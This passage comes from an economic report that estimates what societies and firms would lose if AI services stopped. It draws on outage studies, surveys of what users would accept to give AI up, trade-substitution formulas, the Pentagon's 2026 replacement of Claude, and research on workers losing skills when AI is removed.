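- The effective spread, a measure of what it costs to trade, fell by 4.4 percent.

The proposed explanation is herding. Small investors make plenty of mistakes, but many cancel out if the investors make them independently. ChatGPT gives similar answers to everyone who asks about a stock, so its users tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Besides the fall in volatility, some evidence for this is that prices of different stocks moved together less during outages. The strongest common pattern in the market explained 5.6 percentage points less of their variation.

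If this is right, the drop in trading is a poor measure of society's loss, because investors lost a tool they wanted to use while everyone else in the market had calmer prices and cheaper trading. The study acknowledges that it has no data on what investors asked ChatGPT or on individual accounts, and that it would underestimate the effects if investors switched to another chatbot.

The Italian ban seems to point the other way. Bertomeu and colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened when ChatGPT was unavailable, which makes trading more expensive. In a later article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, they found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and published fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms. The length of the interruption may explain the difference. An outage of an hour or two stops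 some hasty trades, but investors can still use the forecasts that professionals have already published. After a month without the tool, there are fewer forecasts to use. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies also differ in country and period, but if it is right, the same disconnection can help a market at first and harm it later.

He's design would also suit *f*, the term that is hardest to find. A company that records how much work it finishes each hour could get its own value of *f* by comparing the work finished during an outage with the work finished in the same hours of previous weeks. Several providers have outages every quarter, so it wouldn't have to wait long for the next observation.

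### What people would accept to give AI up

Economic output omits much of the value people get from AI, since many use it for free and at home. To estimate this value, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in return for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers drew a demand curve from the share who refused each amount, and the area under it gives the average value of a month's access.

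In March 2026, with 1,908 respondents, the average payment users would need to give up AI for a month was $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. The median was about $11, so half of users would have accepted that much or less. Twelve percent refused even $500, and because the calculation counts no value above that amount, the true average is probably higher.

Multiplying the average monthly valuation in March by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year. Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?* that the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The growth came from additional users, as the average user's valuation had fallen slightly since March. In an earlier experiment, 44 percent of users would have given up AI for a single dollar, according to figures that Collis presented for 2024.

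The survey question is closer to a general withdrawal than anything in the outage data because it covers every chatbot at once. But it describes one person losing AI while everyone else keeps it. A student might demand $200 because her classmates would still have help with their essays, and she might mind less if the whole class lost AI. A general withdrawal would also deprive her of things the question doesn't bring to mind, such as the AI in search engines and customer service, and the work her employer or bank could no longer do without it. The survey could therefore overstate or understate the loss, and there is no way to tell which from its results.

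A month is also long enough for people to find other ways of doing things. Respondents who thought about this would have lowered their price, so their answers mix sensitivity with some vulnerability. No one had to go without AI, and people are often bad at predicting how much they would miss something. A version of the experiment that paid respondents and cut off their access would be more convincing.

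Adding the $172 billion to an estimate of lost output would count some losses twice. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, and if one of them demands $500 because it saves hours at the office, that amount includes part of the loss the employer would report. An analyst could ask separately about private use and add only that. The survey also asked what share of people's work AI "supported", and the answers averaged around 20 percent. This share can't be used as *f* either, because "supported" covers any task that directly involves AI, including those a person could finish nearly as fast alone.

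### From hours to months

Suppose an analyst in the invented economy had seen only the two-hour stop, which caused a loss of 0.1 units. Thirty days contain 360 two-hour periods, so the analyst would multiply and predict a loss of 36 units, about a tenth of the 340 in the table. The error comes entirely from *c* and *k*. In a short interruption, evening overtime makes up for most of the lost work, and stocks keep the rest of the economy going.

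Short outages also miss infrequent work. The 3 September failures happened on a Thursday morning in the United States, early in the month. An outage of the same length on payday, or an hour before a tax deadline, would have interrupted different functions, and a thirty-day disconnection would interrupt nearly all of them.

In a long disconnection, people would also start to switch to any remaining providers and reorganise their work, while those who had lost the skills to do it by hand would struggle. Nobody will therefore ever observe the 340-unit loss, which assumes that arrangements stay fixed for a month, as in the first of Keohane and Nye's two graphs. Real firms would start adjusting sooner. The observed loss after thirty days would be 340 units minus the losses that adjustment had prevented, plus the cost of adjusting.

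The monthly figure is therefore a calculation, and its accuracy depends on its inputs. The analyst can get *f* by timing a few outages. To get *c* and *k*, the analyst has to check, for each critical function, how many days of stock its customers hold, how long a delayed job is still worth doing, and what falls due before the end of the month.

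## Estimating the loss that substitutes cannot repair

Customers who switch to another provider or return the work to people still lose something, because the replacement costs more or does the job worse. The example of the two insurers used an invented figure for this remaining loss, *v*, but an analyst studying a real withdrawal has to estimate it.

Trade economists face the same problem when a country loses a foreign supplier. Hirschman argued that a country's dependence on a trading partner is determined by how well it could replace that partner. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) point out that he and nearly everyone who followed him measured the volume of trade and never calculated how well the partner could be replaced.

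### Measuring the loss of a supplier

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, do calculate it. They imagine that a powerful country stops selling to firms in another country. Those firms then choose their inputs again and buy more from whoever is left, and the measure is how far their profits have fallen once they have done so. Because the firms can rearrange all their purchases, the result describes the medium run and leaves out the chaos of the first weeks. It depends mainly on three things:

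- the share of spending that goes to the sector, such as finance
- the share of that sector's supplies that comes from the country making the cut
- the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily buyers can replace one supplier with another

An elasticity of 6 means if one supplier's price rises 1 percent relative to the others', buyers cut their purchases from it by about 6 percent relative to their purchases from the others. Clayton and colleagues took the two shares from trade and production statistics and the elasticities from earlier studies. They used 6 for goods and most services but only 1.78 for finance, where good alternatives are scarce. They also included domestic producers as substitutes, but poorer ones than other foreign suppliers.

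The table gives some of their estimates for 2019, in log points of profit, which are close to percentages when the numbers are small.

| Who stops selling | Who loses | Loss from goods and other services | Loss from finance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mexico | 10.0 | 3.8 | 13.8 |
| United States | United Arab Emirates | 1.9 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| United States and its allies | Mexico | 17.4 | 8.2 | 25.7 |
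| United States and its allies | United Arab Emirates | 10.6 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| China | Vietnam | 6.7 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| China | South Korea | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

Almost all the harm China could do to most countries would come from withholding goods, chiefly manufactures, whereas much of the harm the United States could do would come from withholding financial services. The average country spends only about 5 percent of its total spending on finance, but the United States and its allies provide 78 percent of the financial services it imports, compared with 54 percent of its other imports, and the remaining providers are poor substitutes.

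The losses are measured in profits, so they look larger than they would as a share of national income. In this model, profits fall by four times the proportional rise in costs, but they make up only about a fifth of national income. Mexico's 13.8-point loss would therefore be less than 3 percent of its income.

### A formula for losing one AI provider

The same reasoning gives a short formula for a provider withdrawal. Suppose a firm buys AI from several providers. Economists usually describe the cost of such a bundle with this price index:

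*P* = (*b*₁ × *p*₁^(1−*s*) + *b*₂ × *p*₂^(1−*s*) + …)^(1/(1−*s*))

Here *p* is each provider's price, *b* reflects how useful the firm finds that provider's models, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution, which must be above 1. *P* is what the firm pays for a unit of AI work when it uses the best mix of providers.

Each term in the sum, divided by the whole sum, equals that provider's share of the firm's AI spending. If a provider with share *w* disappears, the sum shrinks to (1 − *w*) of its former size. The price index therefore rises by a factor of

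(1/(1 − *w*))^(1/(*s*−1))

which is the expression that Clayton and colleagues give for a bundle of foreign inputs.

To get from the price of AI to the firm's total costs, assume that AI makes up a share *a* of those costs and that the firm keeps spending the same share on it. A 1 percent rise in the price of AI then raises total costs by *a* percent. Taking logarithms gives

proportional rise in cost = −*a*/(*s* − 1) × ln(1 − *w*)

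*Geoeconomics*, a set of lecture slides by Maggiori (2026), gives a simplified measure of power that is the same product of three terms. The full formula in the paper reduces to this product when there are no domestic producers, apart from the factor of four that converts costs into profits. The one-off cost of switching, such as testing the new models, is extra.

Suppose AI accounts for 2 percent of a firm's costs. The table gives the proportional (log) rise in total cost.

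| Lost provider's share of the firm's AI | *s* = 6 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 4.6% | 18% |
| 99% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 37% |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The loss depends most on the elasticity, *s*, which is also the number a firm knows least about. In the 90 percent row, lowering *s* from 6 to 1.25 multiplies the loss by twenty. A firm can find *a* in its accounts and *w* in its invoices, but it has no document that records *s*.

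Trade economists have the same trouble after decades of work. Of two published sets of elasticities that Clayton and colleagues tried, one puts motor vehicles at 2.0 and the other at 9.7. The problem is worse for finance. In an earlier version of their paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) used an elasticity of 1.3 for finance and found that finance supplied roughly 75 percent of American power. They took the 1.3 from research on investors' demand for financial assets, which differs from demand for financial services, and they warned that measured power dropped sharply at higher values. In the 2026 version, which uses 1.78 and also changes how it treats domestic producers and other services, finance accounts for 28 percent of Mexico's loss. The two percentages cover different groups of countries, so the elasticity explains only part of the gap, but anyone who quotes either percentage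 should also give the elasticity used.

For AI, an analyst could estimate *s* from how customers divide their spending when one provider changes its prices. This elasticity will differ between tasks. It is high for a firm that sends each translation to the cheapest model and low for one that has spent a year fitting an agent to a single provider's tools. It also rises as firms get more time to adapt, so an estimate from the first week after a price change would overstate the lasting loss.

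Very low values of *s* are suspect. At *s* = 1.25, losing a provider with a 90 percent share makes a unit of AI work 10,000 times as expensive. At that price, any firm would give the work to people instead, so the cost of those people would be a better estimate of its loss than the 18 percent in the table.

### The value of a small second supplier

Going from 90 to 99 percent in the table adds as much to the loss as going from 0 to 90. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) conclude from this that a country that gets 95 percent of some input from one supplier has almost no alternative, but at 85 percent it has a usable one. They argue that a rival provider with only 10 percent of the market would let a medium-sized economy resist much of the pressure.

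Their example is Russia, which began preparing for financial sanctions after it invaded Crimea in 2014. On one estimate, the share of its imported financial services that came from the United States and its allies fell from about 93 to 84 percent. Russia also came to rely less on foreign finance overall. By Clayton and colleagues' measure, the two changes together roughly halved these countries' financial power over Russia. But the data are poor, because statisticians had to fill in many missing figures, and another set of trade tables shows these countries' share almost unchanged.

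An AI customer can apply the same idea. If a firm moves a tenth of its AI work to a second provider, *w* falls from 100 to 90 percent and, at *s* = 2, its potential loss falls from unlimited to 4.6 percent. The split helps only if the two providers don't share a data centre.

The formula also assumes that the remaining providers' prices stay fixed. That is reasonable when one firm loses access, because the business it takes elsewhere is too small to affect prices. But if a provider with 90 percent of the market shut down, the influx of customers would force its rivals to raise their prices or turn people away, so the formula would give only a minimum estimate of the loss.

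### Why spending is a poor guide to importance

The formula measures AI's role by what firms spend on it, so it can understate the importance of an input that is essential but cheap. Clayton and colleagues raised this problem about their own data. Clearing payments in dollars may add very little to recorded exports of financial services compared with the fees for managing assets, yet losing it could harm countries far more.

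Imagine a bank that spends 2 percent of its costs on AI for writing software and 0.1 percent on a model that screens payments for fraud. With the same *s* and *w*, the formula makes the loss from losing the programming tools twenty times as large as the loss from losing the fraud model. But the bank can release its software late, whereas without screening it may have to stop taking payments. The error comes from the assumption that the bank always spends a fixed share of its costs on each input. This implies that it can make up for less screening with more of something else, such as branches or clerks, and keep its output nearly unchanged.

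Falling prices make the problem worse. If the price of AI drops by 90 percent and a firm uses as much of it as before, *a* falls from 2 to about 0.2 percent and the calculated loss falls with it, although the firm would lose the same work. For someone who uses a free chatbot, *a* is zero, so the formula gives no loss, while the average user in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues wanted $124.50 to go without AI for a month.

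*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes strategic inputs as those that many buyers use, that add a lot of value for them and that have poor substitutes. Spending is a poor measure of this added value. An analyst could replace *a* with an estimate of the output that would stop without the input, which the inventory of critical functions provides.

### Losing every model at once

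In a general withdrawal, *w* is 100 percent. The firm has no AI left to buy, so the formula gives an infinite cost. One fix is to count people and older software as competing suppliers of the same work. AI's share of the total is then below 100 percent, and the formula gives a finite cost as long as the elasticity between AI and people is above 1. In the first months, the elasticity could easily be below 1, because a firm that has dismissed its claims handlers can't immediately use the money it saves on AI to rehire trained ones.

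A bottleneck approach starts instead from how much of AI's work still gets done. Let *g* be the share that people and older software can take over, and *e* the elasticity between this work and everything else the economy uses. If all other inputs stay the same, then

remaining output = ((1 − *a*) + *a* × *g*^((*e*−1)/*e*))^(*e*/(*e*−1))

where 1 stands for normal output. When *e* is exactly 1, this becomes *g* to the power of *a*. When *e* is zero, production needs its inputs in fixed proportions, like a car that needs four wheels, and output falls all the way to *g*. The table gives the loss of output when *a* is again 2 percent.

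| Share of AI's work still done | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 30% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 24% | 50% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 15% | 85% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, the loss doesn't depend on the 2 percent spent on AI, because a missing input stops everything that needs it, however little it cost. The left-hand column gives small losses because it lets other inputs fill the gap. Most disagreements about how badly an economy would suffer without some input are about which column is closest to the truth.

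Bhattathiripad and Veetil use a bottleneck model of trade in which all trade between two countries stops and prices stay fixed. They treat inputs as complements, so a steelworks short of coal can't use more of something else instead. Buyers and sellers find new partners for only part of the lost trade. In their model, Mexico would lose about a tenth of its economic activity if its trade with the United States stopped, well above the 3 percent of national income implied by Clayton and colleagues. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Bhattathiripad and Veetil stop Mexico's exports as well as its imports and count sales between firms as activity. But we would expect part of the difference when substitution is hard.

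### The dispute over Russian gas

Germany had to choose between these views after Russia attacked Ukraine in February 2022, when Germans argued about whether their economy could survive without Russian gas. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that gas supplied 26.7 percent of Germany's primary energy in 2021, and that 55 percent of that gas came from Russia.

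On 7 March, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) predicted in *What if?* that stopping all Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent in the short run. They called this "substantial but manageable" and compared it with the 4.5 percent pandemic fall in 2020. Critics expected a collapse. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their entire economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed the economists' models.

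The critics were reasoning from the right-hand column of the table. They argued that a chemical plant that runs on gas can't run on anything else next week, so the damage spreads to the factories that need its chemicals. The economists answered that an economy can substitute more easily than any of its plants can. If a plant closes, its customers can often import the same chemical. Power companies can burn coal, and households can turn down the heating. Even a little substitution greatly reduces the loss. In the 70 percent row, raising *e* from 0 to 0.1 cuts it from 30 percent to 4.2 percent.

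Russia cut off the gas in the summer of 2022, but Germany's GDP declined only mildly. Moll and colleagues concluded that households and firms had adapted much as predicted. Moll and Schularick were evaluating a forecast they had helped write, but Hassan (2023), commenting on their paper at a Brookings conference, agreed that the predictions had come true. Hassan added that the shock may have been major for BASF but not for the whole economy.

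This is strong evidence against the prediction of collapse and weaker evidence for the exact forecast. Bachmann and colleagues had considered an immediate stop in March, but the real one came months later, after firms and the government had time to prepare. Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) gives the government some of the credit for finding new supplies and building up reserves. GDP also understated the harm. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950, although high energy prices would have reduced them somewhat even without the cut-off.

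The German case suggests that adding up what individual firms say they would lose without AI could give a misleading picture of the economy, even if each firm, like BASF, is right about itself. But gas was easier to replace than AI would be in a general withdrawal, because Germany lost one supplier of a standard product and could buy the same product from others. If every model stopped worldwide, nobody could import AI services or goods made with them, and *g* would depend entirely on people and older software.

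Hassan also pointed out that forecasts like the German one assume prices can still guide people's decisions. Expensive gas gave every user a reason to save it, and those who could do so most cheaply saved the most. After a general withdrawal, people who can still do the work by hand would be scarce. Higher pay could draw some of them to the firms that need them most, but a public hospital on a fixed budget might lose its best record-keepers to a bank.

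## Estimating how long society takes to recover

The loss from a shortage of skilled people depends on how long the shortage lasts. The estimates so far give the loss before anyone adjusts and the loss after everyone has adjusted. In between, firms hire, retrain and sign new contracts. More than half of the first year's loss can occur during that period.

### The recovery curve

A recovery curve plots output against time after a cut. Output drops on the first day and then climbs, and the area between the curve and the normal level is the total loss. Output for a single function usually recovers in steps. For example, a new supplier's model adds nothing to a bank's output until it passes the bank's tests, and it may take over a whole task the next day.

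Suppose the invented economy loses all its AI without notice and doesn't get it back. For 30 days it loses 10 of its 100 units a day. By then firms have moved staff back to the most urgent work and restarted older software, which cuts the loss to 4 units a day. After day 180, newly trained people are at work, and the loss settles at 1 unit a day.

| Period | Days | Loss per day | Total loss | Share of the year's loss |
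|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 30 | 30 | 10 | 300 | 28% |
| Days 31 to 180 | 150 | 4 | 600 | 55% |
| Days 181 to 365 | 185 | 1 | 185 | 17% |
| First year | 365 | | 1,085 | 100% |

The loss is 3.0 percent of the 36,500 units the economy normally produces in a year. If nobody adjusted, it would lose 3,650 units, or 10 percent. The table leaves out catching up and knock-on losses to keep the arithmetic simple. It also leaves out what firms spend on hiring and training. Firms could spend up to 2,565 units on hiring and training in the first year and still be better off than if they had done nothing.

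Each day of delay adds a loss equal to the daily improvement being delayed. If firms need 60 days instead of 30 to move their staff back, the economy loses another 180 units (30 days × 6 units a day). If the newly trained people arrive 30 days late, it loses only 90, because they close a gap of 3 units a day. Daily losses are highest in the first month, but the total loss over the next five months is twice as large.

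A recovery time means little unless it is given with a level of output. Here, output returns to 96 percent of normal after 30 days and 99 percent after 180, but never reaches 100. Output counts toward the level whatever method produces it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a whole civilisation could recover without rebuilding today's institutions or technologies.

The 30 and 180 days are invented. Real figures are scarce because few organisations have had to replace an AI system they relied on.

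### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The best documented case is the US Department of Defense, which spent most of 2026 removing Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. By February 2026 Claude was the only leading model on the department's classified networks, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports. It also ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a software platform the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting.

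Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that he also set a six-month period for moving its services to another provider. The formal designation followed in early March.

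The table combines dates from Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), and 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean article that relays the BBC's report of 5 October.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Hegseth announces the ban, with a target of late August |
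| 6 March | 7 | A memo gives the department 180 days, until 2 September |
| 2 April | 34 | A second memo restarts the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September |
| 21 May | 83 | The Air Force issues its own order |
| 9 July | 132 | The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notifies its contractors |
| 10 September | 195 | A senior official estimates that about 90 percent has moved |
| 5 October | 220 | The BBC reports that use has ended |

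The Pentagon quickly found a replacement for Claude. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the formal designation, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that installing a new model is simple. Tests of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI began within days, with 25 "power users" as judges, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). But in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

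Passing the order down took up some of the seven months. The Air Force took 49 days to turn the April memo into an order less than a page long. Its research laboratory sent contractors the formal notice after 98 of the 180 days had passed, although it had apparently told some of them earlier.

Contractors then had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a firm may not know that an application relies on Anthropic. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) quotes Franklin Turner, a government-contracts lawyer, who thought contractors would struggle even to rule out open-source code from Anthropic. An inventory made before the ban would have saved some of this time.

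Other delays were deliberate. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026) describes staff who were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement. People who expect the old arrangement to return have little reason to hurry, and hoping for a settlement was reasonable. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In a separate case, an appeals court upheld the blacklisting by two votes to one on 25 September (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Former officials were still asking that court to reconsider in late October (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials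 urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

The 90 percent figure comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had also led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in describing the move as a success. The figure concerned classified systems, and Michael didn't say whether he meant 90 percent of systems, users or work done, which could be very different amounts. The last 10 percent may well have been the hardest to move.

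Accounts differ on how long it took to replace Claude in Maven. In March a source told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of the software, but Reuters could not establish how long that would take (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". In the account 정 relays, the department finished about two months late because Claude was embedded in many systems, and Maven is mentioned as one of the platforms that used it. These accounts could both be true if Palantir finished early and other systems caused the delay, but neither gives a date for Maven. The two-month figure is also hard to reconcile with the dates, since 5 October is five weeks after the end of August.

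Before the ban, Defense One's sources expected the military to need at least three months to get an equally powerful tool back onto classified networks, and perhaps 12 months or more to replace the capability. Joe Saunders, the head of a defence contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. It actually took about seven months, well below the longer forecasts. But this was a priority for the Defense Secretary, and a regional hospital could not expect its regulators to move as fast.

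The seven months also don't measure an interruption, because Claude kept working during the phase-out, including in the war with Iran. For the most part, the department could build the replacement before it gave up the original. The memo published in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* allowed exemptions from the deadline only where "no viable alternative exists".

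If Claude had instead vanished without notice on 27 February, and its replacements had taken over steadily to reach 90 percent and 100 percent on the same dates as before (days 195 and 220), the department would have lost nearly 110 days' worth of Claude's work. It would probably have moved faster in that case, because the tool would already have been gone. Sudden cuts do happen. *Trump ban on AI access to foreign users* (Alencar, 2026) reports that a US government order led Anthropic to suspend its newest AI in June 2026. *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (Computer Weekly, 2026) identifies the models as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

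It is unclear how much the department still loses after the switch. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed this twelvefold difference to the lack of agents and connections to other software on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform that had never offered Claude, so the comparison doesn't measure the loss from removing Claude.

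Output can also recover before quality does. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. A recovery curve that counts only finished reports would not show those errors.

All of this concerns replacing one AI with another. The only exception is an official's remark that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, with no figure for how much longer it took. The case is good evidence about what happens when a provider withdraws, but it provides very little evidence about working with no AI at all.

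### Whether people can still do the work

After a general withdrawal, recovery depends on how well people who are used to AI can work without it. The customer-support workers described earlier kept some of what they had learned from their AI when it failed. Research elsewhere has found the opposite, and the most cited study is from medicine.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared past examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI for some of their work. The rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp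 detection skills* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. A drop at the low end would be minor, but one at the high end would mean the rate had fallen by more than a third. The doctors were all experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the objections:

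- The study covered only nineteen doctors.
- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.
- The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.
- The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

Age and sex don't seem to explain the result. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27 percent based on the raw percentages, and by 31 percent in a regression that included age and sex. Other differences between the patients could still explain some of the fall. Because the study didn't use random assignment, it can't establish that a withdrawal would cause a drop of a fifth, so someone planning for a withdrawal should treat that drop as a possibility to test.

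Randomised trials deal better with that problem, but they last minutes or weeks and mostly involve people who are still learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of these trials. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students an AI chatbot while they practised mathematics. The students did better during practice, but when they later had to work alone, they did 17 percent worse than students who had practised without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints largely removed the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help scored 50 percent on a later quiz, while those without it scored 67 percent.

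In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) came closest to simulating a disconnection. They gave some participants a chatbot for twelve fraction problems, then removed it without warning and set three more. These participants solved 57 percent of the last three problems and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

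Part of the gap came from how the researchers screened participants. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. In a second experiment, with 667 recruits, they tested everyone before introducing the chatbot. The scores were then 71 and 77 percent, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mostly asked for answers scored 65 percent, while those who said they had asked for hints scored 76 percent, though participants had chosen how to use the chatbot.

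Applying the 6-point gap to a workforce would be a mistake. The participants had used AI for a few minutes, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. The control group had also just practised the same kind of problem, so the gap may reflect missed practice more than lost ability. An accountant with twenty years' experience might lose less than these participants, and a junior who has never done the work without AI might lose far more.

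Two other studies suggest that a manager who picks fallback staff by their current output, or by asking who feels confident, could easily pick the wrong people. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for people who had not asked, though weaker solvers may have asked for help more often. Their scores with AI also overestimated how well they would do without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found no reliable advantage or general loss after the AI was gone, but among 97 participants, those who did best with it tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). People who had used AI also rated their own unaided success more highly than the control group did.

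In the invented economy, the staff whom firms have moved back add 6 units a day from day 31 to day 180, which reduces the daily loss from 10 units to 4. If such a loss of skill makes them a fifth less productive than planned, they add only 4.8 units a day, and the economy loses another 1.2 × 150 = 180 units. It would lose the same extra amount if they were fully skilled but started 30 days late.

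These studies don't show how quickly skill returns, because the researchers didn't follow people for long enough after removing AI. The Polish doctors still used AI for other patients, whereas after a withdrawal they would practise without it every day. Some might return to their old standard within weeks, which would make the extra loss much smaller than 180 units.

### Whether there would be enough people

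The Census supplement that Tabarrok cited indicates that most firms have kept their staff. But a firm that has dismissed nobody can still be short of people if it loses AI, because AI lets the same staff do more. For example, a claims handler might approve 200 claims a day with AI but be able to process only 20 without it. A firm with ten such handlers would need a hundred to keep processing 2,000 claims a day without AI.

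It would have to recruit the other ninety while its competitors are also hiring, or let the backlog grow. Recently trained workers are the most likely to be available, but there are signs that their number is falling.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer science programmes fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18 percent of their students and graduate programmes 27 percent.

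AI may not be the main cause. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a weaker labour market in general. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and may still be correcting for it. US graduate programmes in computing depend on foreign students, so visa rules could account for part of their larger fall. The French central bank's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) attributes a larger role to AI because permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but even there total headcount had not visibly declined.

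The cause of a shortage of trained workers hardly matters in the first months of a withdrawal, but it matters more for the rest of the recovery curve. A programmer who was never trained can't fill a vacancy, whether because of AI or a visa rule. A trained programmer who now works in a shop could return to programming within weeks, while someone who chose a different degree would need years. Most of the students missing from the 2026 intake would not have graduated until about 2030. Nearly all the experienced staff would therefore still be in place for a withdrawal in 2027, but by the 2030s there would be fewer of them and fewer juniors to take over. The 180 days in the invented economy may suit a claims department, which can train recruits in months, but they are too short for work that requires a degree unless there are already people who have it.

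### Exit plans and switch-off drills

An organisation can measure much of this before it loses anything, and financial firms in Europe already have to do some of it. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and insurers to have an exit strategy for any IT service they buy that supports a critical or important function. They must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. They must also document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically.

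These rules cover AI bought as an IT service for such a function. They best suit a provider withdrawal, because a bank that relies on one company's model can name a rival's model as the alternative. That plan would be useless if every model stopped, so to prepare for a general withdrawal, the bank also needs a version that relies on people or older software.

British regulators start with the effect on customers instead. Banks, insurers and other firms covered by the rules must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption that would be tolerable, including how long it could last. Since 31 March 2025, the rules have required firms to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios. The limits apply whatever causes the disruption, so they also cover AI failures.

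An impact tolerance sets a deadline on the recovery curve. Suppose a bank can tolerate two days without payments, but needs five days to gather enough staff to screen them for fraud by hand. The bank breaches its limit on the third day, however well it recovers afterwards. Its average loss over the year might look small, which would hide the breach.

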